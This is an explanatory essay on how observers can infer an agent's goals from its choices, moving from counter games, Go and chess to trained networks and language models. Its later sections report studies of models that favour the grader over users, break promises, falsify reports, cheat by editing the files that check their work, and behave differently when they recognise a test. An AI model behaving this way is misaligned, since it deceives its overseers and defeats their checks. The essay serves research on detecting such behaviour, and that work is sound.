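If the experimenter can't choose environments freely, even the best available choices may leave some differences between goals hidden. For example, changing the starting pile in the counter game will never show whether a patient, perfect player wants to win or to lose. Only a change of rules can do that, and even then the player has to understand the new rules and keep the same goal under them. Someone who plays hard to win an ordinary game may not care about winning an artificial one, and the experimenter would then learn only what that person wants in the experiment.

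## Which tests would separate a player that wants to win from one that wants something else?

The rules of a game do not determine its players' goals. *Cumulative Games* (2020) defines a game in which two players take counters from a pile and keep them, and notes that this definition "does not specify who wins, or what are the players' utilities". An experimenter can therefore change the rules so that different goals require different moves. The three rule changes below are constructed examples for the counter game, not a published protocol. They assume that the player plays perfectly, understands the new rules and expects its opponent to work against its goal.

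### Letting the players take 2

Suppose the players may take 1, 2 or 3 counters, and whoever takes the last one still wins. A player's moves can now affect the result. To win, a player should leave a multiple of 4, because whatever the opponent takes, the player can take enough to bring the total for the two moves to 4. To lose, it should leave one more than a multiple of 4, so that the opponent eventually has to take the last counter.

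| What the player wants | Pile of 3 | Pile of 5 | Pile of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| To win quickly | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| To lose | 2 | tied | 2 |
| The largest lead in counters | 3 | 3 | tied |

With 5 counters left, the collector takes 3 and the opponent takes the last 2, so the collector loses the game but finishes one counter ahead. Taking 1 or 2 would leave it one counter behind.

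Piles of 3 and 5 are enough to distinguish players who want to win, lose or collect. Only a player who wants to lose takes 2 from a pile of 3. Of the other two, the player who wants to win takes 1 from a pile of 5, and the collector takes 3. A pile of 7 distinguishes a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose, but a collector could make the same move as either.

This probe also covers a player that only wants to win but takes 3 from every odd pile out of habit. The habit was harmless under the old rules, but taking 3 from a pile of 5 now loses the game.

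Under the new rules, no pile can separate a player that only wants to win from one that wants to win quickly. Every winning position has only one winning move, and in a losing position every move leads to defeat after the same number of turns.

They also can't separate a collector from a player who grabs as many counters as possible without thinking ahead, because taking 3 is always one of the collector's best moves. Cohensius and colleagues open their paper with a game that separates the two. The pile has 7 counters, and the players may take 2 or 3. If the first player takes 3, the opponent also takes 3, and they tie, with one counter left that nobody can take. If the first player takes 2, the opponent's best reply is 3, and the first player takes the last 2 and finishes one ahead. *Scoring Play Combinatorial Games* (2012) gives another example, in which players take 4 or 5. The smallest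 pile from which the greedy move is a mistake in that game is 13.

### Letting the winner stop

Another test uses the original rules, under which players take 1 or 3 counters and a player who faces an odd pile is certain to win. The test lets that player stop at any turn and collect the win immediately, in which case nobody gets the remaining counters.

At a pile of 7, the quick winner stops. The collector plays on because it can finish one counter ahead, while stopping would leave it level. The plain winner and the player that wants to lose have no preference, since both will win either way. Stopping therefore rules out the collector and playing on rules out the quick winner, but neither choice rules out the plain winner or the player that wants to lose.

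### Adding a risk

Adding a small risk breaks the remaining ties. Suppose that playing on carries a 1% chance that the referee will cancel the player's win at the end, but let it keep its counters. A player that only wants to win should stop. A player that wants to lose should play on, because this is its only chance of losing. The experimenter can attach the risk to stopping instead.

| What the player wants | No risk | 1% risk if it plays on | 1% risk if it stops |
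|---|---|---|---|
| Only to win | tied | stops | plays on |
| Only to lose | tied | plays on | stops |
| To win quickly | stops | stops | stops |
| Only the largest lead | plays on | plays on | plays on |

The two risky offers together separate all four players. The quick winner's answers depend on how impatient it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, a win after three moves is worth 0.81 of an immediate win, so the player will accept a risk of up to 19% to stop. If it uses speed only to break ties, it will play on rather than accept any risk. The ordinary counter game can't distinguish these two kinds of quick winner.

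An experimenter can measure how much a player values winning compared with counters by varying the risk of playing on. Suppose the player values a win at 20 counters. At a pile of 7, playing on gains a lead of one counter but loses, on average, 20 counters times the risk, so the player should play on if the risk is below 5% and stop if it is higher. The experimenter can find this switching point by repeatedly halving the range of possible risks, as with the gambles used to measure rewards.

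We can check this with a pile of 5, where playing on gives a lead of three counters, so the same player should switch at 15%. If it switches at 5% there too, it may care about playing the game rather than about the counters.

### Changing the compensation points in Go

In Go, an experimenter can change komi, the points White receives for moving second, without changing the board. Cohensius and colleagues note that in a game played for score, extra starting points change the final score but not the best moves. A player who only wants the largest margin should therefore ignore komi, while one who wants to win should take it into account.

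Suppose Black can either secure a lead of 8 points on the board or start a fight that will leave it ahead by 12 points half the time and by 2 points otherwise, an average of 7.

| Komi | Black takes the safe 8 points | Black fights | Best for winning | Best for points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Always wins | Wins half the time | Safe | Safe |
| 9.5 | Always loses | Wins half the time | Fight | Safe |

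SAI, the Go program with adjustable imaginary handicaps, would be a good subject for this test because its objective is known. At its most extreme setting, the handicap exactly cancels the lead in the current position, including komi, so SAI should choose the same moves at any komi. With no handicap, komi should affect its choices.

Small changes in komi can greatly affect win rates. When Morandin and colleagues had three strong versions of SAI play against themselves, giving Black two more points reduced White's average win rate from 75.3% to 38.5%.

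The test could misclassify a program that doesn't take komi into account. Morandin and colleagues explain that AlphaGo and its successors estimate the chance of winning from the position alone, whereas SAI also considers the bonus points. A program trained only with a komi of 7.5 might keep aiming for the same target when the komi changes, and an observer could then wrongly conclude that its objective isn't winning.

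### Fast wins and greedy wins in chess

Endgame tablebases can supply chess positions where winning fastest and winning the most material require different moves. The following pair is small enough to check by hand. White has a rook on a1, Black has a king on h8 and a knight on g1, and it is White's turn.

| White's king | Rook to a8 | Rook takes knight |
|---|---|---|
| On g6 | Checkmate | White still has a winning position |
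| On h6 | Checkmate | Stalemate, so the game is drawn |

With the king on g6, a player that wants to win quickly will mate, while one that also likes material may take the knight first. A player that cares only about the result could do either. With the king on h6, taking the knight is stalemate, so a perfect player will do it only if it values the knight more than the difference between a win and a draw. A weaker player might overlook the stalemate.

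The two positions also help separate a main goal from a tie-breaker. In the forum thread *(for Guy Haworth?) Shortest legal mate*, Guy Haworth describes players as narrowing down their moves with an ordered list of criteria. A player whose first criterion is winning and whose second is gaining material will take the knight when its king is on g6 but not when its king is on h6.

For longer wins, the observer has to decide what counts as progress. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* describes a seven-piece position in which mate takes 549 moves. White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part of the ending begins then. So a player aiming for the next promotion or capture has a very different target from one aiming for the fastest mate.

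Changing one detail at a time can also help when the observer can ask questions. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *Teach Me What You Want to Play*, built a robot that learns from a person how to win Connect Four and its variants. In their example, the person shows the robot four pieces in one column. The robot then shows a picture with one of the pieces moved to another column and asks if this is a win, and the person says no. It asks again with all four pieces moved to another column, and the person says yes. The robot asks at most 15 questions for each winning pattern. It doesn't have to infer the pattern from moves, but it learns what counts as a win, not whether a particular player wants to win.

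### Using weak opponents

When every move loses against a perfect opponent, some moves can still be better than others against a weak one. Suppose four counters are left, each player may take 1, 2 or 3 per turn, and the player to move knows that the opponent moves at random.

| Counters taken | Chance of winning | Average final lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | +1 |
| 3 | 0% | +2 |

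Against a perfect opponent, all three moves lose, so a player that only wants to win has no reason to prefer any of them. Against the random opponent, that player should take 1, while a collector should take 3.

A player can also pursue a second goal with less risk of losing when its opponent is weak, as SAI's points-seeking experiments showed. But the observer must compare games played under the same conditions. When Morandin and colleagues ran SAI without points-seeking, it beat the weakest network by an average of 17.4 points as Black but only 7.5 as White. Someone who saw one program play only Black and another play only White could easily mistake this difference for a difference in goals.

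### Mirroring the position

A tie-breaking rule based on move order can look like a goal. In the counter game, an experimenter can expose it by listing "take 3" before "take 1". A plain winner that picks the first of several tied moves will change its choice, but a collector at a pile of 5 will not.

In chess, reflecting the board from left to right leaves the game unchanged as long as neither side can castle. If there are no pawns either, the experimenter can also rotate the board. Swapping the colours, reflecting the board from top to bottom and giving the other side the move preserves the game in any position. A player with a strict preference for one move should prefer the corresponding move in the transformed position.

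Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, found that move order can affect Stockfish even when its scores don't start out tied. Transforming a position changes the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which affects the lines it examines and can change its final score. They modified Stockfish to list the moves of the original and transformed positions in matching order. For randomly generated positions searched 10 half-moves deep, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences between a position and its colour-swapped version. At 20 half-moves it eliminated only 10.0%, though it made about half of the differences negligible.

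Leela Chess Zero also gives equivalent positions different scores. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested it with 400 simulations per position. They used 200,000 artificial positions without pawns for rotations and reflections, and 400,000 positions from master games for each of the other checks. None of the changes in the table should much affect Leela's scores, which range from −1 to 1.

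| Change to the position | Score changes by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

The first row partly reflects a stricter test, since it gives the largest difference among several versions of each position. Large failures were rare, but in the worst examples that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. Deliberately searching for failures found more of them. With 1,600 simulations, the difference exceeded 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2–0.5% of positions found by an evolutionary algorithm designed to maximise it.

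These failures are errors of judgement, because Leela's goal stays the same when the board is turned. They can hide a weak preference from an observer. For example, Leela's default bonus for shortening a game is at most 0.03, which is smaller than many of the differences caused by turning the board.

*Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* presented the findings on LessWrong, where a chess player commented that the search was too shallow and doubted that Leela was superhuman even with 1,600 simulations. The commenter's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of one mirrored position after about 12,000 simulations, which took a few seconds. The researchers replied with rough estimates that an earlier version of Leela had a human-equivalent rating of 3000 with 100 simulations and 3300 with 1,000. The commenter later agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman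 with a few hundred.

The objection was therefore wrong about Leela's strength, but search depth does affect consistency. In Fluri and colleagues' tests with no search, playing the recommended move changed the score by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. That fell to 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200. Martin and colleagues found a similar improvement when Stockfish searched positions from real games more deeply. But on an older set that included many random positions and chess problems, deeper searches made some inconsistencies more common.

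Fluri and colleagues compared scores instead of moves because a tiny change in score can make a program switch between two equally good moves. Moves are therefore a poor test of a program's judgement, but they are useful for detecting ties. If a program's choice changes when the board is mirrored, it probably had no strong preference.

Some players can't reliably read a transformed position. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of cases. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. If one of these models chose different moves on a rotated board, that would be evidence about how it read the board, not about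 its goal.

### How many choices are enough?

Suppose a player has three tied winning moves in each of five positions and chooses the quickest every time. A player choosing at random would do this with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. A player who always prefers speed would always do so, which makes these choices 243 times as likely under that explanation as under random choice.

The five choices multiply the odds that the player prefers speed to choosing at random by 243. If the observer began by thinking that random choice was 100 times more likely than a preference for speed, the odds are now about 2.4 to 1 in favour of speed. The observer should also have chosen speed as the hypothesis before seeing the moves. Someone who checks ten possible preferences afterwards has up to about a 4% chance of finding one that fits five random choices perfectly.

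The calculation also treats the five choices as independent, which they aren't if the positions are nearly identical. A program that picks the first move on its list may pick the quickest win in all five because that move is listed first each time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plain winner has a habit like this, and a one-in-three chance that the habit favours the quickest win. If it otherwise chooses at random, the probability of five quick wins rises from 1 in 243 to 1 in 27. Adding a hundred similar positions would lower that probability only to about 1 in 30.

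Repeating the same position can be even less useful. When Martin and colleagues reran Stockfish on a single processor thread, it produced identical results, so more repetitions would have added no evidence about its goal.

Varied positions are more informative because a habit is less likely to favour the quickest win in all of them. Mirrored copies help rule out habits based on move order, but not a learned preference for, say, quiet moves, because the mirror image of a quiet move is also quiet. Testing for that preference requires some positions where the quickest win is a quiet move and others where it is a capture or a check.

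## What does the behaviour of trained networks and language models show about their goals?

Programmers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning choose its reward function, but not its goal directly. Training adjusts the network towards whatever behaviour has earned more reward. If pursuing either of two goals would earn the same reward in every training situation, the goals are tied, like two winning moves, and the network may learn either one. If it learns the wrong one, it will do well in training and then competently pursue that goal in new situations. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

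### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. An agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

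The reward function was correct, so this differs from rewarding the wrong thing, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls *goal misspecification*. In the report's example, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making those answers right more often.

An agent's success rate can be a poor guide to its goal. In a repeat of the experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava. It picked up coins that happened to be on its route and didn't look for the others.

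This also makes the failure hard to define. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the original definition requires that pursuit of a goal explain the agent's behaviour better than the absence of one, and that the agent earn a low reward. The definition doesn't specify what counts as low, so it is unclear whether an agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels qualifies.

Varying the training levels can help distinguish between goals that fit the agent's behaviour equally well. The more often the original researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent handle coins placed anywhere. Such levels help show which goal the agent has, but training on them also corrects the agent. Other goals may still be impossible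 to tell apart. Getting the coin ends the level, so the agent's goal might be to finish the level without dying, and moving the coin would never reveal the difference.

A rare level that separates two goals has little effect on training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a possible remedy from 2025, minimising regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) instead of maximising the average reward. This might help because a rare level can have a large regret while barely changing the average. There is still no general way to predict which goal a training process will produce. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that a theory that could do this would be an important advance.

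### When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation, because those choices also depend on what the agent expects each action to achieve. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much the observer can predict. They assume that the agent chooses the action it expects to work best, that it correctly predicts the results of its actions in the original environment, and that the observer can also see those results.

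In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the original patients, 40% have a particular blood pressure level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to that level.

The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so A could work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. A looks like the better choice, but the AI may expect it to do up to 40 percentage points worse than B or up to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

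We could rule out B only if A's worst possible result were better than B's best. With the same success rates, this would happen only if more than two-thirds of the original patients naturally had that level of blood pressure.

The range widens if the observer is also unsure about the AI's goal or the accuracy of its beliefs.

| What the observer can assume | A's expected advantage over B, in percentage points |
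|---|---|
| The AI wants the measured outcome and predicts the original results correctly | −40 to +80 |
| The same, but its predictions may be off by up to 10 points | −55 to +88 |
| It predicts correctly, but has its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes | −64 to +82 |
| Nothing links its goal to the measured outcome | −100 to +100 |

Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the data. Some of the AI's beliefs stay hidden even in the original environment. For instance, behaviour can never show whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, which is one definition of treating the patient fairly.

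An observer who knows an agent's goal can sometimes infer its beliefs from its choices. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that if an agent with a known goal keeps choosing well across a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices reveal its model of cause and effect. The observer infers this model by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another as the environment changes.

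Suppose treatment A can help only patients with a hidden condition, and B only those without it. The experimenter varies the share of patients who have the condition, and the AI switches from B to A when the share passes 25%. If it wants to cure as many people as possible, it must believe A is three times as effective as B in the patients each can help. But it might instead believe they are equally effective and value A's cures three times as much as B's. Levine notes that behaviour cannot determine both the goal and the beliefs without further assumptions.

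### Recognising goals assigned to a language model

Researchers can assign a language model a goal and then check whether an observer can recover it. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify both from about 10,000 games totalling 1.2 million steps.

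| What the networks had to identify | Best accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 98–100% | 25% |
| Moral outlook | 34% | 11% |

Motivations are easy to recognise because they lead to different moves. A character who wants wealth keeps choosing whatever brings in resources, as the collector in the counter game keeps choosing counters. But different moral outlooks often lead to the same move, since a character might help someone out of kindness or because it expects a favour in return. Starace and Soule redesigned the grid so that 81% of squares tested the character's values, up from 30%, but one common type of network still never got above 24%.

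The networks got their high score for motivations by choosing from only four options after seeing thousands of labelled examples, so the score doesn't mean that they can infer unknown goals almost perfectly. They also did worse when a language model other than Llama played the characters, so they had probably learned some of Llama's habits along with the signs of each motivation.

The low score for moral outlooks may be partly because the characters didn't always follow the outlook in their instructions, which was counted as the correct answer. One chaotic evil character, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training is the likely reason.

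### Reconstructing the reward from a model's responses

Developers often train a language model using a second network, called a reward model, that scores its responses. Researchers have tried to reconstruct these scores by inverse reinforcement learning, comparing the model's responses before and after training.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, trained small language models to avoid toxic language, with a known classifier providing the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that scores the trained models' responses higher than the original models' responses. Patel and colleagues' version gives extra weight to pairs of these responses that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and pushes the two scores further apart.

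The recovered rewards were tested on how well they classified responses and how far they were from the true reward, ignoring differences of scale and zero point. The results are for one family of methods.

| Which pairs get extra weight | Classification score (1 is perfect) | Distance from the true reward (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Pairs that the reward function misjudges according to the true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
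| Pairs that it scores almost equally or in the wrong order | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was the furthest from the true reward, although Patel and colleagues describe it in their text as the closest. One possible reason is that some pairs are almost tied under the true reward, so a method that requires a clear difference between them rules that reward out. Ng and Russell's rule for choosing a reward function has the same weakness in the counter game.

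Patel and colleagues tested the recovered rewards by using them to retrain a model from its original state. About 6% of its responses were toxic after training with their method's reward, compared with 9% for the ordinary method's reward and 4% for the true reward.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied a similar idea to a larger model, Llama-2-7B, using five known reward models. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, then

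reward = β · ln(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt.

If training made one response to a prompt more likely and another less likely, the first must have received a higher reward. The constant for each prompt remains unknown, like the free value for each state of a softmax agent, so we can't tell from the probabilities whether a response to one prompt received a higher reward than a response to a different prompt.

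To estimate the reward, Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four from the original model. The network's scores agreed with the true reward on 84–88% of pairs and had rank correlations of 0.81–0.89 with it. Models trained on the reconstructed rewards were hard to distinguish from the ones they were meant to reproduce. GPT-4 preferred them in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But a method that trained directly on the responses, without an explicit reward function, did slightly better, so reproducing a model's behaviour is weak evidence of having found its goal.

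The reconstructed reward can still help find faults. Beigi and colleagues split it into components and penalised those linked to excessive caution, which reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. They needed labelled examples of each fault, typically 100 to 500, so the method is less useful for faults that nobody suspects.

Both studies compare their results with the reward used in training, which may not be the goal that the model learned. A method that perfectly recovered the CoinRun agent's training reward would identify collecting coins as the agent's goal. A better check would be to predict what the model does when rival goals lead to different actions.

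### What the grader wants and what people want

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test of this kind in July 2026. It concerns a model's *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves just like one that wants to do what people intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what the model believed about the grader. In one version of the experiment, they did the following:

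1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model under study on these documents.
4. Train another copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
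5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use list comprehensions.

Both styles accomplish the task equally well. If the copies follow the grader's preference in both worlds, the model is *reward-seeking*, which Højmark and colleagues define as basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They also tested a choice between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to copy.

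The method needs two parties who disagree, because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others would share it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would support the law and started using them.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned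 its role least well.

They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions weren't simply following the documents more closely. The size of the increase varied between tasks, and on some it was uncertain.

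In the next experiment, which tested honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
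|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. An observer who saw only the right-hand column might think that training had made o3 more honest. The differences between columns are more reliable than the individual figures, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, probably by mentioning honesty so often.

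Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. These models had learned to cheat by editing the files that checked their work. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, swapping the grader's preference changed the use of list comprehensions by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. This kind of cheating never appeared in the documents, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to please the grader.

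The researchers changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect, which gives better evidence about its motives than ordinary behaviour does. But the result doesn't show why the model follows the grader. The model might have approval as a goal in itself, or it might follow the grader to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later.

The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times, and if the test found no effect in a new model, they couldn't be sure the model had absorbed the documents. The results could also be biased if the documents for one party were more convincing, although this wouldn't explain the change between versions of o3, which all learned from the same kind of documents. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

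### Models that recognise a test

Højmark and colleagues taught the models these preferences through documents partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test, as some models do. In one of their examples, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the disagreement as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. An observer who saw only the code might conclude that both models cared more about users than about graders.

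Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that evaluators see a model in only a limited range of situations. If two goals produce the same behaviour in all of them and different behaviour elsewhere, no analysis of the results can tell the goals apart. A model that recognises tests can behave well in every one, so adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which include the existence of two such goals. Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with a simulation in which agents must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails are always present in the tests but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees too few guardrails. In 100,000 tests of each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use,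 the failure rates were 0.024% for the first and 48.4% for the second.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated ordinary use. On new requests, it always gave the right label. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and often gave no valid label. In 1,440 attempts with reworded instructions for ordinary use, it gave the right label once. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests, but this one was deliberately trained to do so.

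If the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, much of the argument loses its force. Let I be the amount of information, in nats (a unit equal to about 1.44 bits), that the model's observations carry about whether it is being tested. Assuming that tests and ordinary use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary conversations. Then I is about 0.005, and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. With no clues, I is zero and the model must behave the same way in both, so its failure rate in tests is a fair estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

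A limited number of tests can still miss rare behaviour, just as a robot that occasionally makes a bad move can pass many checks. Testers can create rare situations deliberately, but the model may notice that something is unusual. Højmark and colleagues' method partly avoids this because the test can be an ordinary programming task. They are unsure whether the method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

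Hiding the test also doesn't help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in ordinary use. In the original counter game, a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose can make the same moves even if neither knows it is being watched. Similarly, a model that never recognises a test could have learned either of two goals that lead to the same responses to everyday requests. If its developers later let it manage bank accounts, the two goals might lead to different behaviour for the first time.

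## Can looking inside the agent settle what its moves leave open?

Two agents can make the same moves for different reasons, and the difference may show in how they calculate those moves. In the counter game, a plain winner and a collector may both take 3 whenever they can. Anyone who could read their code would see that the plain winner works out only who will win, while the collector adds up counters. They could test this reading by changing the value of a counter from 1 to −1, a number that only the collector's program contains. The collector would then take 1 from a pile of 5.

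A neural network's goal isn't written in its code, so researchers study its *activations*, the numbers it calculates between input and output. They can train a *decoder* (often called a probe), a small classifier, to predict something from the activations, such as where the network's target is. They can also change the activations and see whether the network makes a different choice.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

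Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used both methods on Leela Chess Zero's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They ran the network without the search it normally guides, to test whether it plans ahead on its own. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not.

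The network has a separate list of activations for each square of the board and updates the lists in 15 layers. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original.

One important square was where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. On average, copying its activations in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential square with no obvious role would have lowered it to 37%. A decoder could also predict the square where the next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a decoder trained on a network with random weights.

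In these puzzles, the network works out a later move and uses it to choose the present one. But a player that wanted to lose would also have to look ahead, and so would a program that only imitated a good player. This network's training rewarded something close to imitation, since it learned to predict the moves chosen by an earlier network's search. To establish that the network has a goal, researchers would have to show which outcomes it compares and which it favours. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

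A network can also find a good plan and not follow it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since a decoder could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

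Most of the winning lines (87%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers bias it towards safe play. When they shifted the activations in one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

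The network's separate estimate of the outcome favoured the winning move in 97% of these puzzles, although an observer who saw only the quiet moves might conclude that the network values safety above winning. The search that generates its training data favoured the winning move in 99.4%, so training on these positions would not have pushed it towards caution. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned a preference that makes sense in ordinary games and carried it over to positions where it doesn't. Their intervention is good evidence that this preference causes many of the mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the preference is a second goal or a habit.

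### What a language model believes about its maze

Decoders can also help separate an agent's goal from its beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

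The model made more wrong moves in larger and more crowded grids. It also seemed to be drawn to keys. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict what each square contained, using the model's activations just before it began to reason. The decoder was correct about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls. For each move, they worked out the best choice if the decoded map were the real one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

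Many of the model's wrong moves fit an agent that wants to reach the goal but is mistaken about the layout, so they need not show a lack of interest in the goal. The 57.9% figure probably overstates how many, because an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% compared with 82.5%), so some of the map's errors probably came from the decoder.

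The researchers had stated the goal in the model's instructions, so the decoder did not discover it. An agent trying to avoid the goal square would also need to represent its location.

### Changing the representation and predicting the move

A decoder may find information that the network never uses. A stronger test is to alter that information and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

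In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers found 11 sets of activations that tracked the cheese. Replacing them with activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's preferred move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the preferred move in only 11%.

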